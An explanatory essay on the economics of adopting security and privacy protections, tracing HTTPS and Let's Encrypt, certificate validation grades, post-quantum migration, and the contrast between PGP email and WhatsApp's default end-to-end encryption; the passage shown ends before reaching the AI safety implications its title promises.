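# How Security and Privacy Protections Spread, and What That Implies for AI Safety Features

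## Why a protective feature spreads or stalls

A protective feature is a technical property of a product that lowers the chance or size of harm to its users or to other people. Examples include website encryption and a chatbot's refusal to help someone build a weapon. Some protective features reach nearly everybody while others stay rare for decades, and how well a feature works explains little of the difference. Since about 2000, economists and security engineers have tried to explain why, mostly by studying internet technologies. The same question now applies to AI: which safety measures will companies adopt because they are profitable, and which will they adopt only when required to?

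HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and PGP, a program for encrypting email, both date from the first half of the 1990s, but only HTTPS has become widespread. As of 2020, 95 to 99 percent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Email that only the sender and recipient can read is still used mainly by specialists. Web encryption was also rare for a long time. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, put the number of website certificates, which HTTPS requires, at under 300,000, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

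### Who has to act, and who gets hurt

The adopter is the party that must act for a feature to be in use, such as a website owner, a bank or an AI developer. The feature often protects someone else. For example, a website owner installs a certificate to keep visitors' passwords from leaking.

Defaults, gatekeepers, mandates and liability can each move a reluctant adopter. A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. A gatekeeper is a company that others must go through to reach users, such as a browser maker, an app store or a card network, and that can set conditions. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would ask the user's permission before the first visit to any public site without HTTPS. That decision sets a default for users and also imposes a gatekeeper's condition on owners of unencrypted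 sites. A mandate is a legal duty to have the feature. Liability is a legal or contractual rule on who pays when harm occurs, such as whether the bank or the customer bears the loss from a fraudulent withdrawal.

External harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller, so neither of them takes it into account. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their machines to flood Amazon or Microsoft with traffic. Varian proposed making the operators of the networks where the flood starts liable for the damage. They would then press their customers to install protection, or supply it with the subscription.

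Hidden quality is a property that buyers cannot check before buying, so sellers who provide it cannot charge for it. The idea comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, which uses second-hand cars as its example. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad offers $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on offer.

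Akerlof's own algebra has a bleaker result, in which nobody trades even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars of quality below *p*. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, so the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*.

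Anderson thought the market for security products was one in which buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that a buyer who cannot tell good anti-virus software from bad might as well pay $10 as $20, and that sometimes even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that help. Independent evaluation ought to help too, but Anderson was sceptical of the form it took. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and so has every reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and none satisfied him. That is a small sample, and disputed cases are likely to be the bad ones, but his argument about the vendor's incentive does not depend on them.

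### The adopter's sum

Most of these forces fit into one inequality. Suppose having the feature is worth *v* to an adopter even if nobody else has it, plus *w* times *x*, where *x* is the share of the others who have it. The feature costs *c*. The adopter goes ahead when

*v* + *wx* ≥ *c*, or, for positive *w*, *x* ≥ (*c* − *v*)/*w*.

The right-hand side is the threshold share, below which waiting is the sensible choice. The example that follows is only an illustration, because its numbers are invented and its adopters are all alike.

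If *c* = 10, *v* = 4 and *w* = 12, the threshold is 6/12, or one half. The first adopter bears a cost of 10 for a benefit of 4, a net loss of 6. If everyone adopts, each bears the same cost for a benefit of 16, a net gain of 6. Both situations are stable, since nobody gains by adopting alone or by leaving once everyone has adopted. This is a coordination problem, in which adopting is worthwhile only once enough others have adopted. A lower cost, a penalty for staying out or an agreed common date can each raise the share of adopters above one half, after which the intervention is no longer needed.

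Now suppose *c* = 10, *v* = 1 and *w* = 2, and each adoption also spares outsiders harm worth 50. The threshold is 4.5, meaning that 450 percent of the others would have to adopt. Even if everyone adopts, each adopter pays 10 for a benefit of 3, while society as a whole gets 53 for the same 10. Agreeing on a common adoption date would not help, because each party would gain 7 by dropping the feature the day after. Sustained adoption requires a lasting change in the payoffs.

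| Lever | Term it changes | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or easier installation | Lowers *c* | At *c* = 7 the threshold falls to one quarter; at *c* = 4 it vanishes | *c* must fall to 1 to start adoption, and stay at 3 or less to keep it |
| Bundling with something the adopter wants | Raises *v* | An extra 6 is enough | Needs an extra 9 |
| Fine, surcharge or exclusion by a gatekeeper | Makes staying out costly, with the same effect as a higher *v* | 6, until half have joined | 9 to start; at least 7 for as long as the feature is to last |
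| Liability for harm to outsiders | Moves part of the 50 into *v* | No outsiders involved | 18 percent of the 50 is enough |
| Common date or coalition | Raises *x* at one stroke | Works if more than half take part | No effect |
| Protective default | Cuts the user's *c* to almost nothing and raises *x* | Works | Works on users, provided the company that sets the default has its own reason to |

Hidden quality lowers *v*. For a company selling a product, most of *v* is the higher price or the extra customers that the feature brings in, and a feature that customers cannot see brings in little of either.

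The cost can also depend on *x*. Ozment and Schechter use the example of authentication, meaning proof that a message comes from its stated sender. Bob, who checks signatures, gets an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything, but it may be real if she has never adopted signing. Bob usually cannot know which, so he either accepts unsigned mail and loses the protection, or rejects it and cuts himself off from everyone who has not adopted signing. Rejecting unsigned mail isolates him most when there are few adopters. Adding a cost of 6 × (1 − *x*) for that isolation to the first example raises the threshold from one half to two thirds.

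*w* can also be negative. Anderson and Moore describe a model by Kunreuther and Heal in which one flat owner's sprinkler reduces the fire risk next door, so the neighbour has less reason to buy one. With *v* = 12, *w* = −4 and *c* = 10, adoption starts without help and stops at one half.

### Getting protocols adopted

Ozment and Schechter's own model is more general than this one. Each user has a separate cost and benefit, and in their diagrams each additional adopter adds less benefit than the last. A feature spreads unaided only if users can adopt it in some order where each gains by joining those who already have it. The model also allows for losers, adopters whose costs exceed their benefits even though the group as a whole gains. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the gains are spread across too many people to collect. That leaves compulsion, and whoever compels adoption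 must either cover the losers' costs or face their resistance.

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past the threshold: a global mandate, a mandate for some users, bundling, adoption inside one organisation, coordination among several, and subsidy. Their short case histories include two protocols that spread one organisation at a time. SSH, a secure way of logging in to remote computers, replaced older tools with nearly the same commands, so switching was easy. People mostly log in to machines that belong to their own organisation, so each organisation got almost the full benefit by itself. IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, spread among firms as the basis of private networks for staff. Anderson and Moore count it as a success alongside SSH for that reason. Ozment and Schechter are less positive, because use inside firms gave nobody outside them a reason to join,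 and IPsec did not achieve its wider purpose of encrypting internet traffic in general.

Visa and Mastercard, acting as gatekeepers, required online merchants to use HTTPS, which Ozment and Schechter class as a partial mandate although no law was involved. Merchants and banks complied, but as of 2006 the rest of the web had not followed. A partial mandate leads others to adopt only if it brings the total number of adopters past the threshold, and this one fell far short.

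The paper's main subject was DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names so that forged entries can be detected. Ozment and Schechter ruled out a global mandate as unworkable. They expected three measures together to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit: a US government requirement for its own agencies, bundling with other security tools, and subsidised software. They doubted only how quickly this would happen. Nineteen years later, *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that widespread deployment "has not yet come to fruition". All three measures favoured adoption, but whether they were enough depended on the sizes of *v*, *w* and *c*, which nobody had measured. The 2006 paper had already noted that attackers had easier targets than the name system, which suggests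 that *v* was small.

Engineers reached similar conclusions from case histories. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the internet's main standards body, examined eight case studies. It found that a protocol's early success depended mostly on meeting a real need and benefiting early users before the rest of the internet adopted it. Technical quality mattered much less. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly but spread anyway, because any network could turn it on alone and there was no alternative. SSH trusts an unfamiliar server the first time a user connects to it. Experts criticised this, but users liked it because it spared them the set-up that rival systems required. Multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers, had an efficient design in many respects but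 failed to spread across separate networks, because every router along the path had to support it while most of the benefit went to the applications at the ends.

Thaler and Aboba chose cases "sufficient to justify the conclusions", so the cases are better read as illustrations than as a test. They observed that security holes did not seem to slow a protocol's early spread, since attackers often take an interest only once there are enough users to be worth attacking. Wide use is therefore poor evidence that a protective feature works. WEP, for example, was widely used despite serious flaws in its encryption.

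*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a later paper from the Board, covers defaults, common dates and mandates in more detail. Its first principle is that benefits should exceed costs for each organisation that has to change, not only in total. The evidence on defaults comes from ECN, a method for routers to signal congestion before they have to drop data. ECN became a standard in 2001, but deployment stalled after it crashed some home routers and firewalls began to strip it out. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default whenever another computer requested it. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 11 percent in 2011, 30 percent in 2012 and 65 percent in late 2014, without most site owners having to decide anything. For ECN to be used, however, users' devices and the routers in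 between also had to support it, and that work was still going on in 2017.

The evidence on common adoption dates comes from IPv6, the replacement for an internet addressing system that was running out of addresses. A website that enabled IPv6 first risked losing visitors to a competitor if their IPv6 connections were faulty. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, persuaded competitors to move together, first in a one-day trial with an announced plan to switch back, and then in a permanent launch at which large internet providers aimed to enable IPv6 for at least 1 percent of their users. Thaler credits the launch's success largely to the Society's involvement. Tax incentives in South Korea and Japan and mandates on private companies in Belgium and Singapore did less, and few of them were valuable enough to drive significant deployment. Use of IPv6 rose substantially only some years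 after several regions had run out of old addresses, so it is hard to separate the effect of the launch from the effect of scarcity. The weak effect of the mandates is easier to interpret, because a legal duty counts in an adopter's decision like any other penalty, and a duty worth 2 is not enough for an adopter who needs 6 more to benefit from adopting.

Thaler also warns about the period when old and new versions run side by side, which can last for years because the internet is too large for everyone to switch on the same day. This overlap weakens security because an attacker can claim not to support the stronger protocol and so force a connection onto the weaker one.

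### The seat-belt comparison

People who want security rules often point to car seat belts. American carmakers lobbied against them as expensive and unnecessary, and drivers found them uncomfortable, but a series of laws in 1966–1968 required them in all new cars anyway. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has compared its pledge for software makers to similar safety efforts in the car and aviation industries. Venture in Security's essay *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* rejects the comparison, mainly because attackers study each defence and look for a way round it, while the physics of a crash never changes. A badly configured security tool can also let an attacker in, whereas a belt works the same way in every car. These are good reasons to doubt that a security feature will keep working once the law requires it, and to be wary of laws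 that mandate one technique. They have less bearing on why companies leave out a feature that works. The carmakers' complaint was about *c*, and the drivers' discomfort kept *v* low, much as happens with software. Laws requiring people to wear the belts also came later than laws requiring carmakers to install them. New York passed the first such state law in 1984, some sixteen years after belts became compulsory equipment.

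## Web encryption: from a paid extra to the default

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, every machine that passes the traffic along can read and alter it. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi can copy a password, and an internet provider can insert its own advertisements. HTTPS guards against attackers on the network between the visitor and the site. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) lists three protections: outsiders cannot read the traffic, they cannot change it, and the browser can check that it has reached the right site. An eavesdropper can still often see the site's name and how much data passes, and HTTPS does not protect visitors from a site that is itself malicious.

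The identity check depends on certificates. A certificate is a signed file stating that a public key belongs to a domain name. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check such claims. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, describes the chain of signatures involved. The authority signs with its own intermediate certificate, which is itself signed by a root certificate that ships with the browser. The browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate up to a root it already has, and shows a warning if it cannot reach one. Without this check, an attacker could pose as the site over an encrypted connection.

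Visitors get this protection without doing anything, but the site owner has to set it up. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The owner must learn that HTTPS exists, decide it is worth having, get a certificate, configure the server to use it, and renew it before it expires. Every image and script on the page must also load over HTTPS, or the browser may block it and break the page. Online shops had reason to do this work because customers were entering card numbers and the card networks required it. The owner of a recipe blog had little reason to, because someone spying on what readers viewed harmed the readers, and the owner would probably never find out.

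*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes how expensive and difficult it was for website owners to set up encryption in 2015. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated cheap and expensive certificates alike. One company, StartCom, had given certificates away for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them, which many sites had to do when the Heartbleed bug became public in 2014. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour. A 2013 survey found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were set up correctly, and about 13 percent were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

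Owners also let about 20 percent of certificates expire before renewing them. An expired certificate could do more damage than having none, because browsers warned visitors about expired certificates but loaded plain HTTP pages without a warning. In 2015, 55 to 70 percent of page loads were still unencrypted.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates. It began as two separate projects to build an automated authority, one at Mozilla and the other run jointly by the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The two groups joined forces in 2013, set up a non-profit, and opened the service to the public in December 2015.

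Let's Encrypt issues certificates automatically. A program on the site owner's server requests a certificate for a domain using the ACME protocol. Let's Encrypt responds with a challenge, which requires the program to put a given value in a file at a particular address on the site or in the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Let's Encrypt then checks for the value from outside the server. If the value is there, Let's Encrypt takes this as evidence that whoever runs the program controls the domain and issues the certificate, which the program can install. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, ACME programs completed 266 million challenges, 86 percent of them over the web and 13 percent through DNS.

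This proof depends on the security of the network, because an attacker who can redirect traffic for example.org can also pass the challenge. Aas and colleagues concede that there may be no easy fix. They had to withdraw another kind of challenge after the researcher Franz Rosén showed in 2018 that customers of some shared hosting companies could use it to get certificates for other customers' domains.

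Free certificates and automatic issuance depended on each other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates cannot pay staff to check each one, and software cannot easily obtain a certificate on its own if it has to stop for a payment. Let's Encrypt also made its certificates last only 90 days, while other authorities offered a year or more. Few people want to renew a certificate by hand every three months, so the short lifetime encouraged site owners to automate renewal.

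By early 2019, only 2.9 percent of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, which is less certain than the 20 percent figure suggests. Mirian and colleagues studied certificates that expired between August and December 2017 and were later renewed. Among sites outside the 10,000 most popular, 60 percent of those renewals came late.

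Many website owners never had to decide whether to encrypt their sites. Around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, and several switched it on for every customer. About half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plug-in for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names, and it had more certificates in force than all other certificate authorities combined. The non-profit had 13 full-time staff in May 2019.

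### Pressure from browsers, search and government

While Let's Encrypt cut the cost of HTTPS, browser makers and search engines put sites without it at a disadvantage. Google's search engine began to count HTTPS in a site's favour, though only as "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers also reserved some new features for encrypted sites, including service workers, which are scripts that let a site work offline, among other things. Site owners who wanted these features had to adopt HTTPS, regardless of their views on encryption.

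The White House budget office issued a memorandum requiring HTTPS, but only on federal websites. Felt and colleagues do not mention the memorandum when they explain the growth of HTTPS use elsewhere on the web.

Labels in the address bar reached far more site owners. Google announced in 2016 that Chrome would eventually mark all unencrypted sites as "Not secure". *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) describes how it introduced the label in stages. (This is Emily Schechter, who managed Chrome's security products, not the Schechter of the 2006 adoption model.) From early 2017 the label appeared on HTTP pages that collected passwords or card numbers. In October 2017 Google extended it to any HTTP page where the visitor typed something, and to all HTTP pages in Chrome's private browsing mode. In July 2018 Google extended it to every HTTP page. Google wanted to inform visitors and give owners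 a reason to switch to encryption. It was also helping to pay for that switch as a sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

The table shows how adoption moved on several measures.

| Measure | Start | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 72–95% (2019); 95–99% (about 2020) | Thompson and colleagues; Aas and colleagues |
| Google's list of 100 top sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017); 71% (October 2017) | Felt and colleagues; Schechter |
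| About a million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| The same million, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Web traffic on one Japanese backbone link | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% (January 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

The encrypted share of page loads is far higher than the encrypted share of sites because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, and those adopted encryption first. The encrypted share of page loads also depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and each read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens every result in a new tab, so 10 percent of her page loads are encrypted. The other uses the back button to reload Google between results, which raises the share to 50 percent.

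The encrypted share of page loads has largely stopped growing since about 2020. Most of the remaining unencrypted HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Nobody owns an address like 192.168.0.1, which millions of home networks use at once, so no certificate authority can verify a claim to it. Excluding private addresses raises the encrypted share from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind the most HTTP traffic to public sites and found that, for many, switching was not especially hard but they hadn't got round to it. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, too briefly for any browser label to appear.

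*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reported that Chrome began asking users' permission before opening insecure sites in October 2026, as scheduled. The old label often went unnoticed and appeared only after the connection had exposed the visitor's data. But it was the strongest warning Google could give while HTTP was common, because interrupting people on every other page would have made the browser unusable. In a 2025 trial, the median user saw less than one of the new warnings a week. As more sites adopted HTTPS, Google could be strict with the rest while disrupting users less.

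### Which of these made the difference

These measures overlapped, and Google applied its own to the whole web at once, so there is no unaffected group of sites to compare with. The data still narrow the range of possible explanations.

Encryption began to rise before most of the measures existed. The encrypted share of traffic on the Japanese link was growing from 2014, almost two years before Let's Encrypt opened and three before the first labels. Felt and colleagues connect large sites' early adoption of encryption to publicity about surveillance and tampering with web traffic.

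Let's Encrypt explains much less of the rise in encrypted page loads than its size suggests. Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded it, credit it with significant growth in HTTPS deployment. That is convincing for the number of sites, but Let's Encrypt certificates accounted for only 3.6 percent of connections made by users of Firefox's test version in early 2019, when the encrypted share of page loads had roughly doubled since 2015. The busiest sites bought their certificates elsewhere. Even among 94,000 consistently popular sites that had adopted Let's Encrypt, 75 percent already had HTTPS from another authority. So most of the increase in encrypted browsing came from large companies that could have afforded a certificate all along. Free certificates may have helped indirectly, since Google could hardly have shamed small sites for lacking something that cost $178 a year, but none of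 these studies tests that.

It is harder to say why the large companies adopted HTTPS. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the features reserved for HTTPS, but this is informed opinion rather than measurement. Google's list of 100 top sites allows a rough check on the labels' effect. The number using HTTPS by default rose by 20 in the year to February 2017, or 1.7 a month. Over the next eight months, with the labels in place, it rose by 27, or 3.4 a month. Effective labels could explain the faster rise, but so could the usual course of a technology halfway through spreading, and 100 sites is a small sample.

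The decisions of a few large companies can outweigh all other influences on a country's encryption rate. In the autumn of 2016, only 31 percent of Chrome traffic on Windows in Japan was encrypted, against 59 percent in the United States, although Japanese sites had the same free certificates and faced the same labels as sites elsewhere. Felt and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was cultural, technical or legal. A year later the Japanese figure was 55 percent, an increase that Schechter attributes to a few large sites, including Rakuten and Yahoo Japan, switching to encryption.

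The evidence is better for small sites. Mirian and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found HTTPS on 60 percent of the top 10,000 and 45 percent of the rest. Whether a site had HTTPS was almost unrelated to its age or how recently its owner had updated it. It was also unrelated to the choice of server software, even though Let's Encrypt's installer worked automatically with only some programs. Making HTTPS easier to install for people who run their own servers apparently had little effect on site owners who had never thought of installing it.

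The host did matter. The researchers signed up as ordinary customers with eight of the most popular hosting companies and built test sites to see what each offered.

| Where the smaller site is hosted | Share with working HTTPS | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Free, and on automatically |
| Google | 59.2% | Free, and on automatically for some services |
| OVH | 49.2% | Free, and on automatically for new sites |
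| GoDaddy | 23.8% | A fee or a dearer plan on most services |
| The owner's own servers | 25.4% | Nothing |

At Cloudflare and OVH, which turned on HTTPS for all new sites, small sites had it about as often as popular ones. At Google and Amazon, small sites trailed by about ten percentage points. Price also seems to have mattered more to owners of small sites. When sites outside the top 10,000 changed certificate authority, they moved to Let's Encrypt, which is free, 29 percent of the time, compared with 7.7 percent for sites in the top 10,000.

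These are correlations, and an owner who cares about security may choose Cloudflare for that reason. OVH's middling figure shows that a default for new customers can leave many existing customers without HTTPS. Still, the pattern fits the adoption model well. An owner who gains almost nothing from HTTPS will have it if it is free and somebody else turns it on. Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 largest hosts of smaller sites moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among those sites would rise from 40 percent (their starting figure, not 45) to 69 percent.

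### Extended validation, a quality mark nobody noticed

Certificate authorities also sold better grades of certificate. For the basic grade, domain validation, the authority checks only that the buyer controls the domain name. For organisation validation, its staff also look at business registration papers, and for extended validation they check ownership more thoroughly. GoDaddy charged $60, $103 and $199 for the three. Extended validation was an attempt to solve the problem of hidden quality. Some browsers displayed it differently in the address bar, so visitors who could not investigate a company themselves could see that somebody else had.

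Research that Aas and colleagues cite found that visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference between certificate grades, and by 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had removed the special display or were about to. The display also had a technical weakness, because browsers give every valid certificate for a domain the same standing. An impostor who obtained a basic certificate for a bank's domain could still impersonate the bank to any customer who did not notice that the display was missing.

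Large sites still paid for certificates. Over 83 percent of the top 100 had one of the two more expensive grades, which made up only 18 percent of all trusted certificates. Perhaps their auditors preferred these grades, or perhaps the expense was too small to matter to them. Competition from a free service did not bring prices down. Between 2015 and 2019, none of the five largest sellers cut the price of a basic certificate, and three raised it.

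Browser makers eventually switched from marking sites that used HTTPS to marking sites that didn't, because the old mark could mislead. People took it as approval of whatever was on the page. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, already used HTTPS by 2019. Visitors may overlook the "Not secure" label too, but site owners don't want it next to their company's name.

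### Quantum-resistant encryption

HTTPS is now changing again, to protect against quantum computers. In each connection, the browser and site use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to prove the site's identity. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the algorithms used for both. Protecting key agreement is more urgent, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged certificate can't compromise a connection that has already ended.

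Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, enabled quantum-resistant key agreement across its network in October 2022. Browsers also had to support it, and use rose sharply when the major ones enabled it by default, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These include Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Cloudflare reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that most human traffic to its network used the new method in late October 2025, and the share was still "more than half" in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

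HTTPS itself took more than twenty years to reach half of page loads. The newer change took about three because browser makers and Cloudflare could make it in software they already controlled, without visitors or most site owners doing anything. The figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare separately tracks the connection to the customer's own server, which depends on what that server supports.

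Certificates are slower to change, because they involve long-lived keys and many separate organisations. Cloudflare had planned to finish changing them in 2029, but on 3 December 2026 it brought the date forward to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated (Cloudflare, 2026). The day before, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to hurry. In a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, but it did not name an algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common type of key, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials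 saw no immediate threat.

Google then acted as a gatekeeper again. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gave certificate authorities until 15 March 2027 to stop using keys on one such curve, P-256. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a P-256 key. As a stopgap, Google is asking for stronger keys of the existing kinds, which need not be quantum-resistant yet. It plans to support a new, quantum-resistant form of certificate from early 2027.

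By Hurst's count, this affects about 23 percent of all certificates now in force, issued by eight authorities. Most of their owners will probably never know, because nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline and most sites will get the replacement at an ordinary renewal. In 2015, when owners bought certificates by the year and installed them by hand, three and a half months' notice would have caused chaos. The work now falls on the authorities, above all Google's own authority, which issued about two thirds of the affected certificates. Hurst, who founded it, says it chose P-256 because the shorter signatures made pages load faster. Let's Encrypt had picked a larger curve, so it has nothing to change.

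## Encrypted email and encrypted messaging

HTTPS protects a message only as far as the website's server. When someone writes an email in a browser, the mail provider receives it in readable form, stores it and passes it on to the recipient's provider. Large providers also encrypt the connection between providers, but an attacker on the network can often prevent this. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) explains that mail servers agree to encrypt in an unencrypted exchange, so the attacker can delete the request to encrypt. In seven countries, such attacks exposed 20 percent of the mail arriving at Gmail.

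With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device holds the key to decrypt it. The companies that carry the message can see who wrote to whom, but not what they wrote. PGP has offered this for email since 1991, but few people use it. WhatsApp turned it on by default for more than a billion people in 2016.

### Managing keys by hand

PGP gives each user two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob's private key can decrypt it. Before Alice can send him an encrypted message, Bob has to install PGP, generate his keys, protect the private one with a pass phrase, back it up and publish the public one. Alice then has to find Bob's public key and make sure it is really his, because anyone can upload a key under his name to the public servers that list keys. If Bob loses his private key, he can no longer read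 his encrypted mail. If someone steals it, he has to warn everybody who might write to him, a task for which PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, wished users "good luck!" in his manual.

PGP users check who owns a key through a "web of trust", in which they vouch for each other's keys by signing them. This is hard work even for experts. Valsorda travelled two hours by train to get his first signature from a well-connected user, and went to key-signing parties on several continents, before he gave up on long-term PGP keys. GPG, a free version of PGP, was almost 20 years old when the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike counted only about 50,000 keys in the "strong set", the main group of keys linked by signatures (*GPG And Me*, 2015).

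S/MIME, the main alternative, usually relies on certificate authorities to vouch for keys, much as HTTPS does. Some large companies and governments use it because their IT departments can issue certificates to all staff and distribute the keys. People outside such organisations have to arrange this themselves.

### Tests with ordinary email users

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of the time. They gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five members of a political campaign. A researcher playing the campaign team answered emails and told participants when something had gone wrong. Even with this help, only a third succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted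 messages with only their own public keys, so the campaign team could not read them.

The 1999 study had only twelve participants, all new to this kind of cryptography, but newer software did no better sixteen years later. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked ten pairs of students to exchange tax details using Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to Gmail and other webmail. Nine pairs failed. The tenth needed the full 45 minutes, and one of its members already knew something about public-key cryptography. In seven of the ten pairs, somebody encrypted a message with their own public key, the same mistake as in 1999. One student emailed his private key to his friend along with the password that protected it. Another said that outside the laboratory, "after five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

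Both studies told participants to encrypt, so neither could measure how often people choose to. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky et al., 2022) measured actual use over 27 years of email at a large university, covering 37,089 users and 81.6 million messages. Users encrypted 0.06 percent of the messages, or about 49,000, and signed 2.8 percent. Only 5.46 percent of users had ever used PGP or S/MIME.

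Two people can exchange encrypted email only if both have keys, so when few people have keys, an even smaller share of email can be encrypted. If 5.46 percent of people have keys and people email each other at random, only 0.3 percent of emails (0.0546 × 0.0546) pass between two people who both have them. Signing requires only the sender to have a key, which may be one reason signed messages outnumbered encrypted ones by nearly 50 to one.

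A lack of keys can't be the whole explanation, though. S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted an average of only 3.36 percent of their emails to each other. Stransky and colleagues conclude that managing keys remains a burden even after set-up, and they found less encryption among people who used several email programs. These users may instead have seen no reason to encrypt most of what they wrote, and counts of encrypted messages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

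### One company at both ends

WhatsApp users never handle keys. The app creates them on the phone and registers the public key with WhatsApp's server. When Alice writes to Bob, her app fetches his public key from the server and encrypts the message. Apple's iMessage had worked in a broadly similar way since 2011, but only between Apple devices.

WhatsApp began encrypting messages between Android phones in late 2014 and extended this to every type of phone in April 2016. Meyer (2016), in *Why WhatsApp's Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event*, describes how users got encryption through an ordinary upgrade to an app they already had. Once two people have had an encrypted conversation, WhatsApp never falls back to unencrypted messages, so an attacker can't force the kind of downgrade that affects mail servers. The company had a commercial reason to encrypt, because Telegram, a rival with 100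 million users, was advertising its security. It also had help with the cost, because it used encryption technology from Signal, a smaller messaging app, that a US government fund had helped pay to develop.

WhatsApp's approach is easier than PGP's partly because users trust the company's server to give them the right keys. A dishonest server could supply a false key and read the messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained in 2016 that two users could rule this out by comparing a code on their phones. But WhatsApp's alert for a changed key was off by default, so few people would have known when to check. Another weakness was that users could store unencrypted backups of their chats with Google or Apple. The EFF still welcomed WhatsApp's adoption of end-to-end encryption enthusiastically, since hundreds of millions of people were now using it for the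 first time.

Marlinspike, who led the team behind Signal, argued in Signal's *Reflections* (2016) that email could not have adopted end-to-end encryption the way WhatsApp did. Email is a federated system, meaning that many independent operators run it on a shared standard. He thought such systems get "stuck in time" because no single operator can change them, whereas WhatsApp could add encryption with "a single software update".

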